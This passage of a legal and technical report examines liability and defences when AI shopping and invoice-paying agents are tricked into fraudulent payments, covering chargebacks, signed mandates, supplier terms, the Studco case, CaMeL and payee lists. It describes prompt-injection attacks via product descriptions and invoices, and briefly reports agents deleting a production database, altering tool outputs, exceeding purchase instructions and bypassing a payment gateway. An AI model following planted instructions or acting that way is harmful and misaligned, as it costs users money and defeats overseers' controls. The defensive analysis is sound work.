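Card networks have their own procedure, the chargeback, for taking money back from a merchant. In the shopper case, it gives the consumer a good chance of recovering her $300 because non-delivery is an accepted ground, whether a person or an AI agent chose the shop. Her chances are worse if she claims fraud, and the signed records that payment companies have designed for agents' purchases could weaken that claim further.

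### How a chargeback moves the loss

The issuer is the bank that gave the shopper her card. The acquirer is the bank or payment company that handles card payments for the merchant. A successful dispute would go roughly like this:

1. The shopper tells her issuer that she disputes the $300 and explains why.
2. The issuer credits her account and sends a chargeback through the card network to the acquirer, citing one of the grounds the network accepts.
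3. The acquirer takes the $300 from the merchant, who can send evidence to contest the chargeback.
4. If the merchant has no money left, the acquirer generally bears the loss.

Nuvei, a payment processor, warns merchants that a chargeback can cost them the sale price, any goods they have sent and extra fees. A fraudster running a fake shop may have emptied the shop's account by the time of the chargeback, which gives acquirers a reason to check merchants before taking them on.

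A card payment is easier to reverse than a push payment mainly because the acquirer has agreed to network rules that oblige it to return money on listed grounds, even if the merchant has already spent the money. A bank that receives a push payment has usually not agreed to any such obligation.

According to Nuvei, a cardholder has up to 120 days after the expected delivery date to dispute undelivered goods.

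### Which ground fits the shopper case

Card networks usually define fraud as a purchase the cardholder did not make or authorise, so a merchant's dishonesty alone is not enough. The shopper gave the agent her card and told it to buy something, which makes the purchase hard to dispute as fraud. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Goodwin, explains that under Regulation Z, the US rule for credit cards, a payment is authorised if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin says this arguably covers an agent that went beyond what its user allowed.

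Merchants can also rebut fraud claims through Visa's optional programme, Compelling Evidence 3.0, which identifies cardholders who took part in an online purchase and later called it fraudulent (Visa, 2026). The programme targets dishonest customers, but it could also affect an honest customer who disputes a purchase on the wrong ground.

Misrepresentation describes what happened more accurately, since the site pretended to be a well-known shop. But it is harder to prove, because the shopper would need to show what the site displayed, and only her agent loaded the page. If the fraudster has taken the site down, she depends on the agent having kept a copy.

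A claim that the goods never arrived needs much less evidence. The cardholder has to show what she ordered and when it was due, and the merchant then has to show delivery. A careful fraudster might mail her a cheap trinket to get a tracking number. She would then have to argue that the goods were counterfeit or not as described, and the agent's record of the order would matter again.

Regulation Z lets a credit card customer dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, even if she authorised the payment. Regulation E gives a debit card customer no such right, so she relies on the card network's rules when a parcel doesn't arrive.

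Some US banks are reportedly trying to limit their exposure. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now tell customers that the customers are liable for what AI agents do with their accounts. Such terms could weaken a customer's claim that a payment was unauthorised, but they have no obvious bearing on a claim that goods never arrived.

### What the networks' agent programmes change

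Mastercard announced its Agent Pay programme in April 2025. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* explains that the network registers and verifies each agent before letting it transact. The network then issues the agent a token, a credential that replaces the card number and makes each payment traceable. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes tokens tied to one authorised agent, and separate identifiers for agents' purchases so that banks can apply different risk rules to them.

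A token can also carry limits. Under Visa's partnership with OpenAI, users can cap spending, restrict the types of merchant and choose which purchases need approval, according to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a company newsletter. In a protocol from Stripe and OpenAI, each token works only for one merchant and one total, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*.

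Many of these safeguards protect merchants from bad agents rather than shoppers from fake shops. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants verify agents and avoid malicious bots, but a fake shop could still take payment from a verified agent. Limiting the token to one merchant would help if the shopper had named the real shop when she set it up, but not if the agent requested the token after landing on the fake one.

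Visa now has explicit rules for purchases made by agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates them to 18 April. Goodwin says the company providing the agent must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. TinyFish quotes a rule that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

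That wording probably does little harm to the shopper in this case. A person who buys from a fake shop herself can still dispute the payment when nothing arrives. If Visa treats the agent's purchase as hers, she should have the same right, though she couldn't argue that she never authorised the purchase.

It is less clear how this rule fits with Visa's "zero liability" promise, under which cardholders do not pay for unauthorised charges. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Visa has confirmed that the promise covers purchases initiated by AI agents. But it would give cardholders little protection for these purchases if every one counted as their own. Perhaps it protects them mainly when someone steals their agent's token or when a stranger's agent uses their card.

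Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them. Card networks normally distinguish purchases the cardholder takes part in from charges a merchant makes later to a stored card. An agent's purchase from a shop its user has never visited fits neither category, so on Mastercard's network, rules written for other situations have to determine who pays.

TinyFish found no dispute code for agents' purchases in either network's public guides, and no place in a dispute file to record the user's instructions to the agent. Visa requires order confirmations to be available for 120 days. The shopper has 120 days from the expected delivery date to dispute the charge, so if Visa's period runs from the order date, the confirmation could disappear before her deadline.

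American Express has gone furthest in accepting losses. In April 2026 it launched a scheme to protect eligible US cardholders whose registered agents make a purchase in error, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. The scheme could help with problems that chargebacks handle badly, such as an agent ordering the wrong item from an honest shop. It is unclear whether being fooled by a copied website counts as an agent's error.

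### What a signed mandate proves

A mandate is meant to provide the missing evidence of what the user wanted. The user signs it with a secret cryptographic key, usually kept on her own device, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes the mandate after she signs it, the check fails.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses three mandates. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, describe how they work when the shopper is present to approve each step:

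| Mandate | What it records | What her signature shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | What she wants to buy and when | She approved this description of her request | Whether the agent searched faithfully |
| Cart | The item, price and delivery details | She approved this order and nobody has altered it since | Why the agent proposed it |
| Payment | Permission to pay the merchant | She approved this payment | Whether the merchant is honest |

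In this version, the agent drafts the mandates and the shopper signs them. The merchant's side checks the mandates before it accepts the order. Its payment processor then verifies the signature on the payment mandate and starts the transfer.

If an agent shops while its user is asleep, she can't sign the cart. She could sign only her intent in advance, and the agent would have to complete the order with its own key. The agent's signature would show which agent placed the order, but not that the user had seen the order. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses this kind of signature to show a merchant that the network has approved the agent.

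The issuer may see much less than the merchant does. It can tell from Visa's identifiers that an agent made the purchase, but without a place for the mandate in the dispute file, it may have to decide without reading what the shopper signed. Mastercard and Google are working on this. In March 2026 they released Verifiable Intent, which links the consumer's identity, instructions and the outcome in a single record, according to AlgeriaTech.

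Such a record would help the shopper more if her instructions were precise. If her signed intent names the real shop and the payment went to another merchant, she has good evidence that the agent departed from her instructions. But a purchase of black boots from a fake shop would match a signed request for "black boots under $300". Either record would help with a claim that nothing arrived, because it shows what the merchant was supposed to send.

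### A valid signature on a manipulated choice

A signature protects a document only from the moment of signing. Debi and colleagues tested what happens if someone manipulates the agent before then. They built a working AP2 shopping system from four agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In the main attack, a dishonest merchant hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first.

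Without the attack, the system made sensible suggestions in all ten trials, apart from a minor glitch in one. With the attack, it ranked the planted product first in all ten. In six of them, the choice clearly contradicted what the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. The attack worked without breaking or forging a signature, because it took effect before there was anything to sign.

The researchers also tried an attack in which a malicious user asked the system for other customers' details. The attack exposed another person's data in two of ten trials and partly succeeded in three more.

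This small experiment measured which product came first, not whether anyone paid a fraudster, and a shopper who read the cart before signing could have refused it. Ten successes in ten trials are also compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. The researchers used one shopping request, prompts they wrote by hand and a model that Google has since superseded, and they tested no defences. Newer models may resist the same text better.

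FBT Gibbons says AP2's mandates counter prompt injection that changes an agent's instructions while it is passing an order on. That seems right for changes made after signing. But if hidden text influenced the agent's choice before signing, the shopper signs a valid order for something she would not have chosen. Mastercard acknowledges that credentials can be valid but "misaligned with intent".

A signed mandate can count against a shopper whose agent was tricked. It gives the bank her signature on the item, the price and the payment as evidence that she authorised the purchase. Without it, the bank may have little more than a card number and a login. The hidden text that led the agent to choose the item is in the product page and perhaps the agent's logs, neither of which is part of the mandate. To contest the purchase as unauthorised, she may have to get those logs from the agent's supplier.

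The same difficulty could arise in the company and small-business cases if firms start signing mandates for bank transfers. A bank would offer the mandate as evidence of consent, although the mandate's terms would still have to cover the disputed payment.

### Disagreement over who should pay

The Payments Association, a UK trade body, surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers in the first quarter of 2026, according to Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks*. It asked them about an example in which a customer asks an agent only to research options, but the agent makes a £2,000 purchase.

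| Who should pay | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It depends on the circumstances and contracts | 24% |
| Several parties should share the loss | 21% |
| The AI vendor or model provider | 18% |
| The payment service provider | 15% |
| The consumer | 13% |
| The merchant | 9% |

Only 9% chose the merchant, who normally bears the loss after a successful chargeback. Retailers have an obvious interest in not naming the merchant, and with a sample of 100, small differences between the other options are unreliable. The example also concerns an agent that exceeded its instructions with no fraudster involved. Still, some respondents' confidence must be misplaced, since 41% said they were very confident that they understood who is liable.

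Among larger retailers, 29% blamed the AI vendor, compared with 12% of small and medium ones. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney took a similar view in November, saying AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The attorney was speaking at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company owned by large banks. Card networks can't easily make AI providers pay through a chargeback, because a chargeback takes money from the merchant, which is usually not the agent's supplier.

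Lawyers and payment companies also disagree about how much remains unsettled. Goodwin considers the division of losses between customers and their banks "sufficiently clear" and sees the main uncertainty between users and the companies that provide agents. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment processor Worldpay, describes liability among merchants, issuers and agent platforms as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud. The shopper's case is easier to resolve if she disputes the missing goods. It is harder to decide who pays when an honest merchant delivers what the agent ordered to a customer who never wanted it.

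### Payments with no dispute process

Payments that an agent makes in cryptocurrency have almost none of this protection. Coinbase's x402 protocol, for example, lets a website respond to an agent's request by demanding payment. The agent signs a transfer of stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, and the site then provides what the agent asked for, without any person having to be involved. The payment settles at once, and FBT Gibbons points out that neither the consumer nor a bank has any right under the protocol to reverse it.

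Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens or undo a transfer, but they usually act only on a request from a court or the police. Seeking such a request may be worthwhile after a theft the size of the one from Grok's wallet, but it is hardly practical for a $300 pair of boots or the $3 licence key that Zscaler found a website trying to sell to AI agents.

The Payments Association says Coinbase reported more than 100 million payments in x402's first six months, mostly for developers' tools and services, so shops are not yet its main users. But some systems let an agent pay in more than one way. Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol, announced in March 2026, supports both cards and stablecoins. A shopper who tells her agent to find the cheapest way to pay could therefore lose her right to a chargeback, without knowing it, because the agent chose stablecoins to save a small fee.

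A merchant can still offer refunds, and a supplier could promise to compensate users, as in the scheme that pays fixed sums from a deposit when an agent breaks a rule. But someone has to set up that protection before the payment. If the agent in the shopper case had sent $300 in stablecoins to the fake shop, the consumer would probably bear the loss or have to try to recover it from the agent's supplier.

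## Claims against the agent's supplier and the fraudster's bank

A deployer that has lost money can try to recover it from the company that supplied the agent or the bank that held the fraudster's account. An insurer that has paid the deployer's claim can do the same through subrogation, the right to pursue whoever caused the loss. But the insurer gets only the deployer's rights, subject to any limits the deployer agreed to when it signed up for the agent. In the company case, those limits and a US rule that lets banks ignore the payee's name would probably leave little to recover.

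### What suppliers' contracts allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The limit applies to claims for negligence and defective products as well as breach of contract. The terms also provide the service "as is", exclude consequential losses, and make the customer responsible for deciding where a person should review the model's output.

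Suppose the company built its own agent on Anthropic's model and paid $1,000 a month for the model. The most it could recover is $12,000, less than 5% of the $250,000 loss. To recover the whole loss, it would have to spend $250,000 a year on the model.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers has a similar limit but is slightly more generous, because OpenAI promises that the services will match their documentation in all material respects and lifts the limit for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It also excludes all liability for beta services, so the company would get nothing if the agent feature that paid the fraudster was still in beta. A version dated 1 January 2026 kept the 12-month limit, according to ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms.

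Both suppliers promise to indemnify business customers (cover what they have to pay someone else), but only for intellectual property claims. A supplier may pay if a model's output infringes someone's copyright, but it has not promised to cover a payment order to a fraudster.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for transactions their agents carry out and tell them to raise errors promptly with the bank or payment provider. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that the wallet preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes. In the shopper case, the remedy would again be a chargeback.

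Hua and colleagues, who designed the scheme that pays users automatically from a deposit, describe the 12-month limits as part of the recourse users have today, and point out that the sums may not match users' losses. But the limits only cap what a customer can recover after winning a claim, and neither company's business terms promise to pay a customer whose agent was tricked. Suppliers sometimes pay anyway. After a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database, the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund, but he did so out of goodwill, which doesn't give an insurer a claim to take over.

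A court might not enforce every such term. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that disclaimers that put all the responsibility on users could be unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. That argument is stronger for the shopper than for the company, because courts expect businesses to protect their own interests when they sign contracts.

Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. Anthropic's business terms require arbitration, in Dublin for UK customers and San Francisco for American ones. The owner in the small-business case would almost certainly spend more than £900 on arbitration in Dublin.

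### Proving breach of contract or negligence

To win a contract claim, the company must show that the supplier made a promise and broke it, and that the breach caused the loss. Proving the promise may be the hardest part, because a supplier that disclaims accuracy has promised very little. The company would do best if the documentation described a specific safeguard, such as the agent always asking a person before paying a new account. If the agent didn't ask, the company could say exactly what went wrong and how it led to the payment.

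The supplier would probably reply that stolen money is a consequential loss, which its terms exclude. That argument is reasonable if the company bought access to a general-purpose model and made the connection to a bank itself. It is weaker if the supplier sold an agent specifically to pay invoices, because paying the wrong person is the most direct way such a product can fail.

Many companies will buy an agent from a software firm that builds on someone else's model. Such a company has a contract with the software firm but usually none with the model's developer, so the developer's limit on liability doesn't bind it. However, it can't sue the developer for breach of contract and would have to show negligence.

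To win a negligence claim, the company must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. American and English courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. If an agent's mistake burned down a warehouse, the owner could claim for the building, but the $250,000 is a purely financial loss.

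Courts apply this rule mainly because one careless act can cause financial losses to a huge number of people, as a flaw in a widely used model might, and because negligence claims would let customers escape limits they had accepted in a contract. They make exceptions mostly where the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's finances, as a professional adviser does. A firm that advertised its agent as a reliable check on invoices might come close to taking on that responsibility, but a model developer that tells customers to verify outputs does not.

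The company would also have to show what a careful supplier would have done differently. No supplier can yet stop every prompt injection, so a successful attack doesn't prove carelessness, but leaving out a common safeguard might. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis in which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct that seems reasonable now may look negligent once industry standards become firmer. The supplier would also point to the company's own choices, such as letting the agent accept new bank details by email.

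Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who built, altered or used an AI system can no longer blame the system for the harm, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. The supplier therefore can't avoid a claim by saying that the agent acted on its own, but neither can a deployer. A claimant suing the supplier for negligence must still show that it was careless and that negligence law covers the financial loss.

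Plaintiffs have had some success against an AI supplier in another field. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* (Li) describes a 2024 ruling that let job applicants pursue claims against both employers and Workday, whose software screened candidates for them. The court only allowed the claims to proceed, and the case is about discrimination, which has its own statutes.

Evidence could be a problem in any of these claims. The supplier may hold the only full record of what the agent read and did, so the company would depend on its opponent for proof. The record may also be wrong. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform, which found that the agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

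### Why the EU's new product liability rules are unlikely to help

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. The victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive's definition of damage makes a claim difficult. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was used only for business, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data was used for any professional purpose. The directive's introductory text says that "pure economic loss" should not by itself trigger liability, and money sent to a fraudster is a loss of that kind.

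Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help the company or the small business even if they were in the EU. If the shopper were in the EU, they could claim for family photographs that a defective agent deleted, but not for the $300 it paid to a fake shop.

### When the agent harms someone else

Courts are much more willing to make a deployer pay when its software harms an outsider. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

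A deployer may also have to honour what its agent buys. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, an agent can probably bind its user to a purchase that nobody reviewed. An individual can cancel a transaction made in error if she had no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. But in the shopper case, cancelling would only entitle her to repayment from the fraudster.

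So the deployer is responsible to others for its agent's mistakes but has little chance of recovering the loss from the agent's supplier. In the company case, if the invoice was for a real debt, the company must still pay the business it owes.

### The fraudster's bank and the Studco case

Victims may want to sue the fraudster's bank because it has money and may have had warning signs. But section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code protects the bank when a payment order gives one person's name and another person's account number. The bank may rely on the number and doesn't have to check that the name matches, unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people.

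The Fourth Circuit's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025) shows how strong this protection is. In October 2018 Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, was sent new bank details in emails that appeared to come from Olympic Steel, its supplier for over nine years. The emails came from "Olysteel.net" instead of Olympic's real domain, "Olysteel.com". The new account was at a small credit union in Virginia, although Olympic was based in Ohio. Studco didn't check the new details and sent four payments totalling $558,868.71.

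The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, a longtime customer of the credit union. She had answered a job advertisement and believed she was handling money for a property business. The credit union's software detected that her name didn't match Olympic's and recorded a warning for each payment. But it produced hundreds or thousands of warnings a day, many for trivial differences like a missing initial, and nobody routinely read them. The fraudsters took the money, investigators never identified them, and Studco had to pay Olympic again.

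A trial judge ordered the credit union to repay the full amount, plus legal fees, because reasonable procedures would have revealed the mismatch. The Fourth Circuit reversed in March 2025. It held that knowledge under section 4A-207 means actual knowledge, so what the credit union would have learned with more care didn't matter. The court thought that making banks review every discrepancy would defeat the purpose of automated payments. It also thought Studco should fairly bear the loss, because Studco had dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong account number.

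Judge Wynn agreed with the result but thought someone at the credit union might have known about the mismatch. On 25 October, two attempted overseas transfers from Taylor's account triggered a sanctions alert, and the compliance manager began investigating. Studco's last two payments, worth more than $150,000, arrived in November. An employee who looked at the earlier warnings during that investigation would have seen the mismatch.

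Even so, Judge Wynn thought Studco had sued the wrong bank. If the fraudster's bank knows about a mismatch and accepts the payment anyway, the payer's bank doesn't have to pay it, and the payer doesn't have to pay its own bank. The payer then claims a refund from its own bank, which recovers the money from the fraudster's bank. The Second and Seventh Circuits also prevent payers from skipping a bank in the chain. The Studco majority didn't rule on this.

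The company in the running case would face the same obstacles. If its agent entered the real supplier's name with the fraudster's account number, section 4A-207 would protect the fraudster's bank unless an employee there knew about the mismatch. If the hidden text made the agent change the name as well, there would be no mismatch and the section would not apply.

Banks' use of AI may complicate the test. The Fourth Circuit asked whether any "individual" at the credit union knew about the mismatch. If a bank used an AI system to screen the warnings and the system flagged a likely fraud, the bank could argue that it knew nothing until a person saw the result. The wording of the ruling favours that argument, though a company might find it hard to accept if its insurer says that deceiving its agent doesn't amount to deceiving the company.

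Section 4A-207 gives the company one possible claim against its own bank. A business doesn't have to pay for a misdirected transfer unless its bank can prove the business had notice that the money might be sent by account number alone. Banks commonly include that notice in their account agreements, so the claim will probably fail, but the company should still check its agreement.

### Checking the name before the money leaves

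Studco's payments triggered warnings only after they reached the credit union, and Studco never saw those warnings. Confirmation of Payee, the UK's name-checking service, tells the payer before the money leaves if the name doesn't match the account. A similar check in October 2018 would probably have told Studco that the account was not Olympic's. Banks in the euro area have had to offer such a check since October 2025.

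British payment law also lets banks rely on the account number, so a mismatched name doesn't by itself make the fraudster's bank liable. In practice, however, British payers have a chance to stop the payment. The UK makes the fraudster's bank share the cost of reimbursing authorised push payment (APP) fraud, even if no one there knew about the fraud.

A name check would not stop every payment by a deceived agent. The fraudster could include the account holder's real name in the hidden text and claim that she collects payments for the supplier. The names would then match, and only comparing the account with the supplier's stored details would reveal the fraud.

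### What the company or its insurer could recover

Suppose the company bought its agent from a software firm for $12,000 a year, under a contract that limits the firm's liability to a year's fees. The software firm uses another company's model.

| Possible source | Main obstacle | Likely recovery from the $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster or account holder | Someone has to find them while they still have money | Whatever is left |
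| Fraudster's bank | It must have known about a mismatch, and the company may have to claim through its own bank | Probably nothing |
| Company's own bank | It must have broken the rules on security procedures or lack proof of notice about account numbers | Up to $250,000, but rarely |
| Software firm | It must have broken a promise, and the contract limits the claim | Up to $12,000 |
| Model developer | There is no contract, and negligence rarely covers financial loss | Probably nothing |

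The company's best chance of recovery is usually to get the money back before the fraudster moves it. Apache, the oil company whose staff paid fraudsters about $7 million, recovered much of it, while Studco recovered nothing. The company should therefore contact its own bank and the fraudster's as soon as it discovers the fraud, without waiting to work out which insurance clause applies.

The insurer has little reason to sue the software firm in either case. If it paid $225,000 under the computer fraud cover, winning the full $12,000 would reduce its cost to $213,000, before legal fees. If it paid only $100,000 under the social engineering cover, and the policy follows the ISO form, the insurer would get nothing until the company had recovered the $125,000 it lost beyond the insurer's payment and the $25,000 deductible.

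Proof of gross negligence could change this if the contract lifts the limit in such cases, as OpenAI's does. The insurer might look for evidence that the software firm knew its agent followed instructions hidden in invoices and kept selling it without a warning. That search could be worthwhile if the insurer had paid $225,000, but if it had paid $100,000, it would be suing mainly for the company's benefit.

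## Agent designs that prevent or limit fraudulent payments

A company can recover little from its agent's supplier or the fraudster's bank, so it has good reason to stop a fraudulent payment before the money leaves. It can make the agent harder to deceive, or restrict which accounts a deceived agent can pay and how much it can send. Restrictions are more dependable because ordinary software can check an account number against a list without judging whether an invoice is genuine.

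### How often attacks succeed against current models

AI companies train their models to ignore instructions planted in the material they read. Anthropic publishes detailed results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

| Model | Test | Attempts and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
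| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
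| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing the web in Anthropic's own software | 129 scenarios | 0% |

VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, from a system card released in February 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the other figures after Anthropic published the Opus 5 system card in July.

The number of attempts matters a lot, because a fraudster can email a new version of a false invoice every day at almost no cost. If each attempt on Opus 4.6's graphical interface had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded in 86% of cases. The actual figure was 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

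Opus 5 did far better, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, although that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. In September Anthropic described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. But *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding attacks that work, but fraudsters also have a financial incentive to find them. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

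Training a model to ignore planted instructions also does little against an email that gives false bank details. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models on eight scenarios from a study in which researchers attacked live agents, often by claiming authority they didn't have. The models that completed the test refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The most expensive model refused only half, so paying more doesn't guarantee a more cautious agent.

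### Filters on what the agent reads

A deployer can also screen incoming material. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model tell it apart from instructions, and offers a separate tool called Prompt Shields.

Filters are fairly easy to add, but an attacker can reword text until a filter misses it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite studies in which fixed filters blocked fewer than 30% of new techniques for getting round a model's rules. Two attacks succeeded against spotlighting in Kodathala's tests on simulated banking tasks. Defences tend to look weaker once an attacker knows about them and adapts, so a low success rate for a fixed set of old attacks is not very reassuring.

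Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a filter that catches 99% of attacks has failed, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. That seems right for an agent with unlimited access to a bank account. But if something else caps the loss, a filter that stops most false invoices is still worth having.

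### How CaMeL would handle an invoice

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, does not rely on recognising an attack. Its designers assumed that hidden text might fool any model that reads it, so they kept that model away from the agent's tools. Willison explains the design with an example about sending an email. Applied to the £900 invoice, it would work like this:

1. The owner asks the agent to pay a named supplier's invoice, using the bank details in her supplier records.
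2. One model, which sees only her request, writes a short program. The program fetches the invoice, gets the amount, looks up the supplier's account and sends the payment.
3. Another model reads the invoice and returns the amount. It has no access to the bank or any other tool.
4. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source. The account number comes from the owner's records, and the amount comes from the invoice.
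5. Before the payment goes out, the software checks those labels against a policy. The owner might accept an amount under £1,000 from an invoice, but never an account number.

The hidden text never reaches the model that writes the program, so it can't add a payment or change where the account number comes from. It could still make the other model misreport the amount as £990 instead of £900, but the extra £90 would go to the real supplier.

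If the owner had instead asked the agent to pay the account printed on the invoice, the software would have labeled the fraudster's account number as untrusted, then blocked the payment or asked her to approve it. It would have done the same with an account number from an ordinary false email, because the check depends only on where the number came from.

Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. It therefore offers no protection if a criminal has taken over the user's account and writes the request.

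### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Designs like CaMeL deliberately give up some usefulness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper in which 11 researchers recommend several designs that stop an agent from attempting arbitrary tasks.

Researchers usually use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, to measure how many ordinary tasks an agent can still complete with a defence in place and how many attacks succeed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The agent completed 59 tasks with Progent and the same number with the paper's own defence, also called SecureClaw. Progent let 24 attacks through, and SecureClaw let through four. The tests used adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL, which may have affected their scores. Tallam and Miller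 give an earlier completion rate of 67% for CaMeL.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 task runs. Without the checks, it completed about twice as many, but a few attacks succeeded.

Their own agent, Randori, can mark chosen data from a document as trusted. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request.

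The same thing happens in the small-business case if the owner lets invoices supply the bank details. CaMeL's designers exclude such payments from the threats it is meant to stop, and Garby and colleagues think they show a limit of this whole type of defence. Tracking where data came from can't distinguish a supplier's real account number from a fraudster's if both arrive on invoices, so the deployer needs another source for the number.

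A firm with good supplier records would probably lose fewer tasks than these tests suggest, because some of the tasks that CaMeL blocks require the agent to act on whatever a document says. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found that more capable models also lost fewer tasks.

They also found a weakness in systems with several agents. In their demonstration, three agents, each protected by CaMeL, had to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent passed hidden text from the applicant database to the messaging agent, which treated it as part of its own instructions and emailed the data to an outsider. A firm that has one agent read invoices and another pay them could have the same problem.

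Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents send each other instructions separately from untrusted data. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the fix.

CaMeL also takes time to run and maintain. Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models could add more than ten seconds when an agent has ten documents to read. Their estimate uses response times for GPT-4, a much older model, and a ten-second delay hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days. Maintenance is a bigger burden, because someone has to write a policy for each tool the agent uses and revise it when the firm's processes change.

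### Payee lists the agent can't edit

Both invoice frauds require the agent to pay an account the deployer has not used before. A rule that allows payments only to known accounts would therefore stop them, whether the fraudster used hidden text or an ordinary email.

*NOMOS* (2026) describes software that checks each payment order before it goes out. It allows a transfer only if the user named the recipient or the account has paid that recipient before. In one test, a user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained planted instructions to send money to a stranger. The agent followed the instructions, but the software blocked the transfer. It also blocked an attempt to leak private data in the reference field of a $0 transfer, but it would have allowed the same transfer to a known payee.

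Relying on payment history also means that a fraudster's account counts as known after a single payment. If nobody noticed the £900 loss, the agent could pay him again next month.

A payee list also fails if the agent can edit it. In the company case, the fraudster could first ask the agent to update the supplier's bank details and then send an invoice. The payment would match the list because the agent had just added the fraudster's account. The agent can propose changes to the list but should not have the credentials to make them.

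Kodathala built a gateway that keeps such rules on a separate server, where the agent can neither read nor change them. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it blocked all seven transfers and other actions that attackers induced, but it also blocked one legitimate first-time payment. The test was small, but it gives a fair idea of the trade-off, since the rule can't distinguish a new supplier from a fraudster.

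The gateway works only if every payment goes through it. When Kodathala left two agent systems' built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools instead and never called the gateway. A deployer should therefore make sure the agent has no other way to reach the account. The deployer could also ask its bank to enforce the list. If the bank then paid an account that wasn't on the list, a US company would be in a stronger legal position.

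### Caps on amounts and numbers of payments

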